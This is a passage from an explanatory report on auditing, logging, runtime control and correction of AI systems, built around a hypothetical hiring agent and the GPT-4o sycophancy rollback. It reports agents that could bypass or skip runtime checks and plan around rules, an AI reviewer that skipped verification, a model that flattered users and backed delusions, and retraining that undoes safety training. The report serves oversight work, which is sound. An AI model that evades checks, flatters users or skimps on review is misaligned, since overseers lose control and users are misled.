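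Code and traces are probably more useful than weights for auditing a hiring system, but weights could well be more useful for auditing a frontier model that might help to build a weapon. An audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because a finding of no problems means very little without that information.

### Graded audits for frontier developers

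Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, turn this advice into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels cover the whole company as well as its models:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, limited internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
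| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; all models and relevant internal communications | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
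| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and consider AAL-4 infeasible for now. The cost estimates are rough, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels, since qualified auditors are much scarcer.

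Auditing the whole company matters because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the others. The public model may be well controlled while an internal version has fewer safeguards and more permissions. A company may also change a filter or add a tool the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop a level when these change materially. This is sensible, but there is no agreed definition of a material change, and too low a threshold would leave companies that often change their systems permanently uncertified.

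Some assessments had already reached AAL-1 when the proposal appeared, and testing by the British and American government institutes had found safety problems that developers fixed before release. AISI has continued this work, including with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Such a test provides valuable evidence about one model, but it doesn't show whether the company follows its own release rules or keeps riskier versions in-house, which the higher levels are meant to check.

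Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so their employers would gain from more auditing. This is a reason for some caution about the cost estimates and timetable, though it doesn't affect the argument itself. The proposal also leaves out companies that only build on someone else's model, such as the hiring software company. According to the paper, an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. That seems too strong for faults like the surname query, which an auditor could find and prove without knowing anything about the model's training.

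### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

In most audits, including those under New York's Local Law 144, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, and AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, forbids such payment. But the auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

Other professions typically cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An audit firm with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the cap may have to be higher, or that firms take on other work. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited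 company to pay for the audit.

EU law already contains parts of a better arrangement. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can appoint independent auditors and, if it finds non-compliance, recover its costs from the company. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before release, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The company pays for that assessment but can't reward a lenient assessor with more work. National authorities could use the same model for hiring software.

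Accreditation is a check on auditors' competence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know, and national accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. This makes the certificates more trustworthy, but it doesn't qualify anyone to search a language model for hidden abilities or to test a hiring agent for bias. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate accreditation for frontier auditors. They also propose an oversight body with the power to revoke that accreditation, like the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron scandal.

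Independent researchers have less protection than invited auditors. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use, and sending fake CVs to a hiring agent probably breaks them. In 2020, an American federal court found that researchers who planned to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles would not commit a computer crime merely by violating the sites' terms. The ruling did not give them a right to keep their accounts or access to logs. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith research that follows established practices. That condition matters because the same fake CVs could come from a competitor or from an applicant trying to game the agent.

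### Where logging meets data protection

Data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Six months of the hiring agent's logs contain the CVs of about 72,000 applicants, most of whom the agent rejected.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company may keep data that another law requires it to keep. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page. Each law therefore defers to the other, and neither settles what happens when they conflict.

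Suppose a candidate who applied on 3 January 2028 asks the employer on 1 March to delete everything. The employer can probably keep her trace until 3 July, but the exception doesn't cover keeping her CV on a list for future vacancies. To keep the trace after 3 July, it needs another reason, such as an open complaint. It is less clear how much of the trace the exception covers before then, because Article 12 doesn't list the fields to record. An employer that wrote down in advance why it needs the CV and the database's answers would be in a much better position than one that logged everything.

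Data on ethnic origin or health are subject to stricter rules. The exception in Article 4a for finding and correcting bias covers providers as well as deployers, and also AI systems that are not high-risk. The original Act allowed it only for providers of high-risk systems. The legal basis is already available, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk requirements start in December 2027. The company may not share the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. It must also meet these conditions:

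- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company uses pseudonyms, strong security and limits on re-use.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- Its records explain why it needed these data.

These rules protect applicants, but the limits on sharing and keeping the data make an audit harder. On a literal reading, an independent auditor is an "other party" and can't see the applicants' ethnic origin. The employer would have to run the auditor's program itself and hand over the totals. Once the employer has corrected a bias and deleted the data, nobody can check the original calculation. It should at least keep the program, the totals and the date, none of which has to identify anyone.

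### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after users deleted them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete.

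The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. If so, the remaining logs would understate the copying, even if the publishers searched all of them. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June.

The order also covered business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. A hiring company without one could have promised applicants that their CVs would be deleted within a month while the order required OpenAI to keep the text.

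In October 2025, the judge approved the parties' agreement to end the general duty to preserve new logs from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. In November, the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

A de-identified sample was a more proportionate answer than preserving everything indefinitely, and it suits a claim about how often something happened. But a rejected candidate needs her own trace, so her lawyer would do better to ask for a narrow order that preserves the traces from one employer and one period. The AI Office's power to make a company retain data could serve the same purpose in the EU, and it should be used just as narrowly.

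### Ways to share less

Pseudonyms are the easiest protection to add. The software replaces each name with a code and stores the key elsewhere. The records are still personal data for anyone who can reverse the codes, and a detailed CV can identify someone without her name. If each surname gets its own code, an auditor can still see that the agent searched for surname 17 while the candidate's old references mention surname 52. Replacing every surname with "[name]" would hide this fault.

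Encrypting each applicant's entries with a separate key helps with erasure. The company keeps the keys in a different system, perhaps under another organisation's control, and destroys an applicant's key to erase her data. The unreadable entries stay in place, so the fingerprints that reveal tampering still match. At 32 bytes each, keys for 72,000 applicants take up only 2.3 megabytes. The main difficulty is managing the keys carefully, since a forgotten backup of a key defeats the erasure and a lost key destroys evidence that somebody may need.

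On-site access lets an auditor read sensitive material without taking a copy. Nuclear inspectors work this way, and companies preparing a merger use similar "clean rooms". This requires travel and supervision, and makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. Remote access can offer similar protection if the auditor's program runs on the company's servers and returns only results. Casper and colleagues warn that even these results can leak a model if someone can use them to reconstruct its weights. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a version of remote access with Anthropic and AISI in which protected hardware shields both the model and the auditor's tests. The tests covered only small systems that were not in real use.

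A zero-knowledge proof limits access the most, because it lets an auditor verify a statement about hidden data without seeing the data. The hiring company could commit to its log by publishing a fingerprint of it, then prove that the recommendation rates in the log are 30% for men and 24% for women. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is tolerable for two percentages but much less so for every step of a large language model. Neither the fingerprint nor the proof can show that the log is complete or that its entries are true.

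## Can a running system be stopped and corrected in time?

Even an authority with full access to the records may get them too late to help. By the time it works out what happened to application 4471, another candidate may have the job. How fast a correction can work, and what it needs from the records, depends on what has to be corrected:

| Correction | In the example | What it needs from the records | Typical speed |
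|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Hold a rejection email | The steps of the current run, before the email goes out | Milliseconds for a software rule, minutes or hours for a person |
| Halt the system | Switch off the agent | Little, beyond a reason to do it and a list of unfinished runs | Minutes |
| Change the system | Restore the old version, change the instructions, add a filter or retrain the model | The version behind each decision, and examples of the fault for testing the repair | Hours or days, often weeks for retraining |
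| Repair past decisions | Screen rejected candidates again | Every affected run, with its content | Days to months |

Halting is the simplest of these, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires the means to do it, but it can leave work unfinished. If the employer stops the agent while it is working on 20 applications, some candidates may have a decision in the database but no email. The traces show where each run stopped, so a recruiter can finish the work by hand. Halting doesn't reverse rejections the agent has already made.

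### Rules that check the next step

Blocking can prevent harm only if something checks the action before it happens. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares the usual ways of controlling an agent. An instruction such as "never email a candidate without approval" makes a violation less likely but can't prevent one. Permissions prevent actions, but they normally ignore what the agent did earlier, so an agent that may read CVs and send emails can do both in any order.

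Their alternative is a rule that takes the earlier steps into account:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, s is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ holds shared facts about what other agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. One such rule for the hiring agent could be:

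- π = 1 if s is a rejection email and P contains no recruiter's approval dated after the candidate's latest score
- π = 0 otherwise

This is what it would do in four runs:

| Run | Steps so far | Proposed step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 38; recruiter approves the rejection | Rejection email | Allowed |
| 2 | Score 38 | Rejection email | Blocked |
| 3 | Score 45; recruiter approves the rejection; candidate sends a fuller CV; score 70 | Rejection email | Blocked |
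| 4 | Work-history search returns nothing; score 38; recruiter approves the rejection after four seconds | Rejection email | Allowed |

Ordinary permissions would treat all four runs alike, because the agent is allowed to send emails in each. The rule also needs few computing resources, since the software only has to store whether a recruiter has approved the rejection since the last score. Because the same inputs always give the same result, an auditor can check the decision later, provided the log records which version of the rule applied.

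Run 4 shows the surname fault, and the rule lets it through because there was an approval. The company could add a rule that pauses a rejection if the CV claims several years of work and the database returned nothing. Suppose 200 of the 600 applicants a month who really have no work history in the database claim several years of work. Adding the 330 people the fault affects, the company would have up to 530 paused rejections to check each month. At five minutes each, this would take a recruiter about 44 hours. That workload is manageable, but the company would have to anticipate this kind of fault to write the rule.

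Rules of this kind can't solve some other problems. The gap between men's and women's recommendation rates shows up only across runs. The shared facts could include a running count, but the rule would then have to specify which candidate's email to block. Software can also block only the steps that pass through it. An agent that can write and run its own code might send an email by another route, so Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting or isolating that ability in high-risk uses.

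They also assume that agents don't plan around the rules, an assumption they call reasonable for current agents but fragile. Models that often consider whether they are being tested may well start to consider which rules apply to them.

An agent usually has to satisfy many rules at once, and the framework combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the estimated chance of a violation is 5% under each of ten rules, v is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An employer that blocks everything above 30% would then block the action, even though the estimate for each rule is only 5%. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent. If all ten estimates depend on the same fact, such as the presence of an address in the email, the true risk may be much closer to 5%. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running new rules in a mode that only flags violations before allowing them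 to block actions.

The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops software of this type. In Kyvvu's version, the rules' results aren't yet real probabilities, because nobody has compared them with enough actual violations. Kyvvu's version also relies on the agent to call the checking software before each step. Kaptein and Khan warn that a check the agent can skip offers no guarantee, so a buyer should ask what happens if the agent doesn't make the call. The buyer should also ask what happens if the checking software breaks down. In the hiring example, no email should go out until somebody repairs it.

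In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour surrounding AI with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such guards work well for approvals, but a guard against rejecting qualified people would have to read CVs about as well as the agent does. It would probably use AI too, and might make the same mistakes.

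### Repairing the rules instead of the model

A company can change a rule much faster than it can retrain a language model. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) bases a repair system on this difference. One component proposes an action, and a separate "Safety Oracle" scores how safe the action is and how uncertain that score is. The surrounding system also measures how well people have audited cases of this type. If the score is too uncertain or the auditing too limited, the system holds the action and sends the case to an audit queue. Otherwise, it allows or blocks the action according to the safety score.

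When the audits reveal a fault, the company releases a small patch to the safety layer without changing the component that proposes actions. Each patch has a version number, a signature and test results, and the company can withdraw it if it causes new problems. Every logged decision includes the version in force, so an engineer can find the decisions a bad patch affected.

Malomgré and Simoens tried this in two demonstrations. In one, a learned scoring system wrongly rewarded 4,927 points on a three-dimensional grid. Twelve rounds of patches removed all these errors and kept the rewards for all 783 points that deserved them. The other used 15 invented cases in which an assistant drafts replies to patients. At first, the software allowed six replies and sent nine to a person. After two patches, it allowed nine, blocked six and sent none to a person.

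The demonstrations show that the mechanism works, and Malomgré and Simoens claim no more than that. The software was tested on the same patient cases before and after the patches, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle new ones. Even if it had handled 15 new, randomly chosen cases correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 18%.

For the hiring agent, a patch would be a good stopgap. The software company could release the rule about empty searches the same afternoon and take a few days to fix and test the query. The patch would stop wrong rejections from going out, but the scores would stay wrong until the company fixed the query.

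### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Many employers rely on people to catch what the software misses. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington (2025). Experiments suggest that human review is much weaker protection than it sounds.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview. Each time, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two of the candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates.

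When the AI's recommendations were biased, participants' choices followed the bias. For well-paid jobs, one version of the simulated AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so about 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, participants favoured them about 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, participants favoured those about as often. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

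The participants were members of the public, not recruiters, and nobody's job was at stake. But the experiment shows why individual review is bad at catching this kind of bias. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so accepting the AI's choice was never an obvious mistake. The bias became visible only across many decisions, and each participant saw just four sets of CVs.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which type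 they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still shifted the results. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

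The two studies disagree about how much people rely on AI, perhaps because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (too much trust in a machine's advice) and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on their own kind of task, and the studies that did find the bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares participants from the US Military Academy and the general public, found more distrust than trust. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and rejected correct advice significantly more often.

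But expertise doesn't reliably protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

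Training doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients after a 20-hour AI course, and could consult ChatGPT's answers. Those whose answers contained deliberate errors did significantly worse, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

Warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, in which ChatGPT-5.1's advice contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For the hiring agent, a traffic light would help only if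 the rating models had access to both the CV and the search result and detected the conflict between them.

The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar with an AI model as the reviewer. When the model was told that 3% of drafts contained errors, though the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When it was told the true rate, it always checked something and no errors got through. It corrected every wrong figure that its checks exposed. The study was small and tested a model rather than people, but its results probably apply to human reviewers too. A recruiter who sees only "38, little experience"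 has almost no chance of noticing the fault, but has a decent chance if the empty search is shown next to the CV.

### Reviewer time and system speed

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues set a time limit equivalent to 48 seconds per CV, to match the pace of real screening. At that pace, one recruiter could review 400 applications in five hours and 20 minutes. The employer could then truthfully claim that a person had reviewed every decision, even though participants working at this speed copied most of the AI's bias. A careful review takes about five minutes. In that time, an agent that needs 20 seconds per application can finish 15, or far more if it handles several at once.

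For this reason, the agent should wait for the reviewer, at least before it sends a rejection. A person who checks decisions after they have gone out will always be too late to stop them. A delay does little harm in hiring, but it would make an agent useless for work that needs a response within seconds, such as blocking card fraud. In that kind of work, software rules have to block the action, and people can only check samples later.

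Reviewers also need the power to act. EDPS (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, identifies as mistaken the assumptions that the people overseeing a system have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means to override it. In interviews after the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. The employer could start by telling reviewers to open the CV whenever the agent reports that experience is missing.

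Logs show how often recruiters change a recommendation, but not how many mistakes they miss. To estimate this, the employer can slip invented applications with known errors into the queue. If recruiters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. This is one of the few direct ways to measure whether oversight works, and it takes less than two hours of review time. But planted errors can only resemble faults that somebody has thought of, so the test may overstate how well recruiters catch new ones.

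### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

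Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills and behaviour, which generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for a new version measured sycophancy. But some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and released the update.

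The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people reward flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the trial. The hiring employer would have the same problem if it trained the agent on recruiters' approvals and then judged it by how many of its recommendations they approved.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
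|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | User feedback and internal signals make the problem clear; late that night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

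The fault was therefore live for about three days before the first repair, new instructions that only reduced the problem, and about five days before the old version was fully restored. OpenAI carried out the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

That is fairly quick, but the conditions were very favourable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them complained publicly within days. OpenAI also ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version. Rejected job applicants don't see each other's results, so a hiring agent could have a worse fault for months without a similar outcry.

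OpenAI corrected the system and promised to test for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to stop a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. But it doesn't seem to have repaired the harm already done, since neither of its statements describes any attempt to contact people who had received bad advice. Repairing that harm would be very hard for a chatbot company, which rarely knows what people did with its answers. An employer can more easily find the people affected, because it has a list of everyone it rejected.

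### Ten days from fault to repair

Suppose an update to the hiring agent introduces the surname fault on day 0. As before, the agent handles 400 applications a day, and the fault affects 2.75% of them.

| Day | What happens | Applications since the update | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The update goes live | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | An engineer reads 100 random traces and finds suspicious empty searches | 2,800 | 77 |
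| 9 | She repeats the searches under former surnames and confirms the fault | 3,600 | 99 |
| 10 | The company restores the previous version | 4,000 | 110 |

Most of the delay comes before anyone suspects a fault. Cutting the rollback from a day to an hour would spare about ten people. Reading 15 traces every day instead of 100 once a week takes about the same effort, but would turn up the first affected trace after about three days on average. (On any given day, the chance that 15 traces include at least one is 34%.)

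The employer could also act on day 7, before it is sure. Halting the agent until day 10 would mean 33 fewer people are affected, but recruiters would have to spend 100 hours reviewing 1,200 applications themselves or leave them waiting. It would be better to pause only rejections that follow an empty search, which protects the same 33 people and lets the agent process everyone else. The employer would lose very little if its suspicion were wrong.

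Before rolling back an update, the company should save the faulty version as evidence and check what else the update changed. If it also closed a security hole, restoring the old version reopens the hole, and a small patch may be safer.

The rollback protects people who apply from day 10 onwards. To help the other 110, the employer has to find them among 4,000 applications, and how easily it can do that depends heavily on the quality of the logs. If 5% of applicants really have no work history in the database, the 4,000 runs include 200 harmless empty searches as well as the 110 wrong ones.

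| What the log contains | Whom the employer must check | Time at five minutes each | Affected people it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search with its result | 310 people with empty searches | 26 hours | None, if the log is complete |
| Every search, but no results | All 2,920 people rejected | 243 hours | None, but only if the employer pays for the full review |
| Full traces for a random 10% of runs | About 31 people with empty searches | Under 3 hours | About 99 |

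With full logs, the work takes four recruiters less than a day. Without the search results, it takes them about a week and a half, and the employer may decide not to do it, since the AI Act doesn't oblige it to screen anyone again. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault and that the agent rejected everyone the fault affected. The log also needs to include the software version for each run. Otherwise the employer can't easily tell when the fault began and may have to search months of earlier applications.

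Finding the 110 people is useful only if the employer can still offer them something. If they deserved interviews at the same rate as everyone else, 27%, about 30 of them lost an interview because of the fault. If the employer filled the posts within a week, those 30 might get an apology and perhaps compensation, but not the job. If it waited 14 days to send rejections and kept a few interview places open, it could correct all of these mistakes before the candidates received an answer. Applicants would dislike the wait, but a delay longer than the usual time to find a fault makes it possible to reverse many decisions that would otherwise be final.

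### What cannot be taken back

A delay only helps if it comes before an email is sent. If the hiring agent sends one candidate's health details to another, the employer can switch the agent off, fix it and apologise, but the recipient still knows the details. Blocking is the only correction that fully works for actions like this. It can make sense to hold every email that a monitor flags until a person has read it, even though most of the flags are false alarms.

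Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about much larger risks. Recovering from failures and learning from them is a good strategy when the failures are tolerable, but not for systems whose failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society. For those systems, they suggest using the same techniques to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can act before the system reaches a critical stage.

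Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it ran the model on its own servers. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," said Roetzer, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. A recall order from the European Commission could bind the developer, but it couldn't retrieve those copies either.

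A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can restore an earlier version whenever it likes. Open weights can therefore make a single agent easier to correct, but a dangerous model almost impossible to withdraw.

A developer might therefore try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. This is one use of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular information or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. Another use is to remove someone's personal data. It is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped giving it in response to ordinary questions.

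Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 200 multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject before unlearning and 25% afterwards, which is what guessing among four options would achieve. The knowledge may still be in the weights despite the low score. A stricter test is to retrain the model briefly on the answers to 100 of the questions and then ask it the other 100. If its score jumps back to 80%, and the answers to the first half don't reveal those to the second, most of the knowledge was still there.

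The stricter test is justified because a little retraining was enough to undo safety training in the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite. The effects of some unlearning methods may last longer, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them in the same way. A developer that has tested only the model's answers therefore shouldn't claim to have removed anything.

The hiring company rarely needs unlearning. If the language model prefers men, the company can try removing names and other signs of sex from CVs before the model reads them. It can then use matched pairs of CVs to check whether the preference disappears. The company can make this change in a day and reverse it as quickly if the results get worse.
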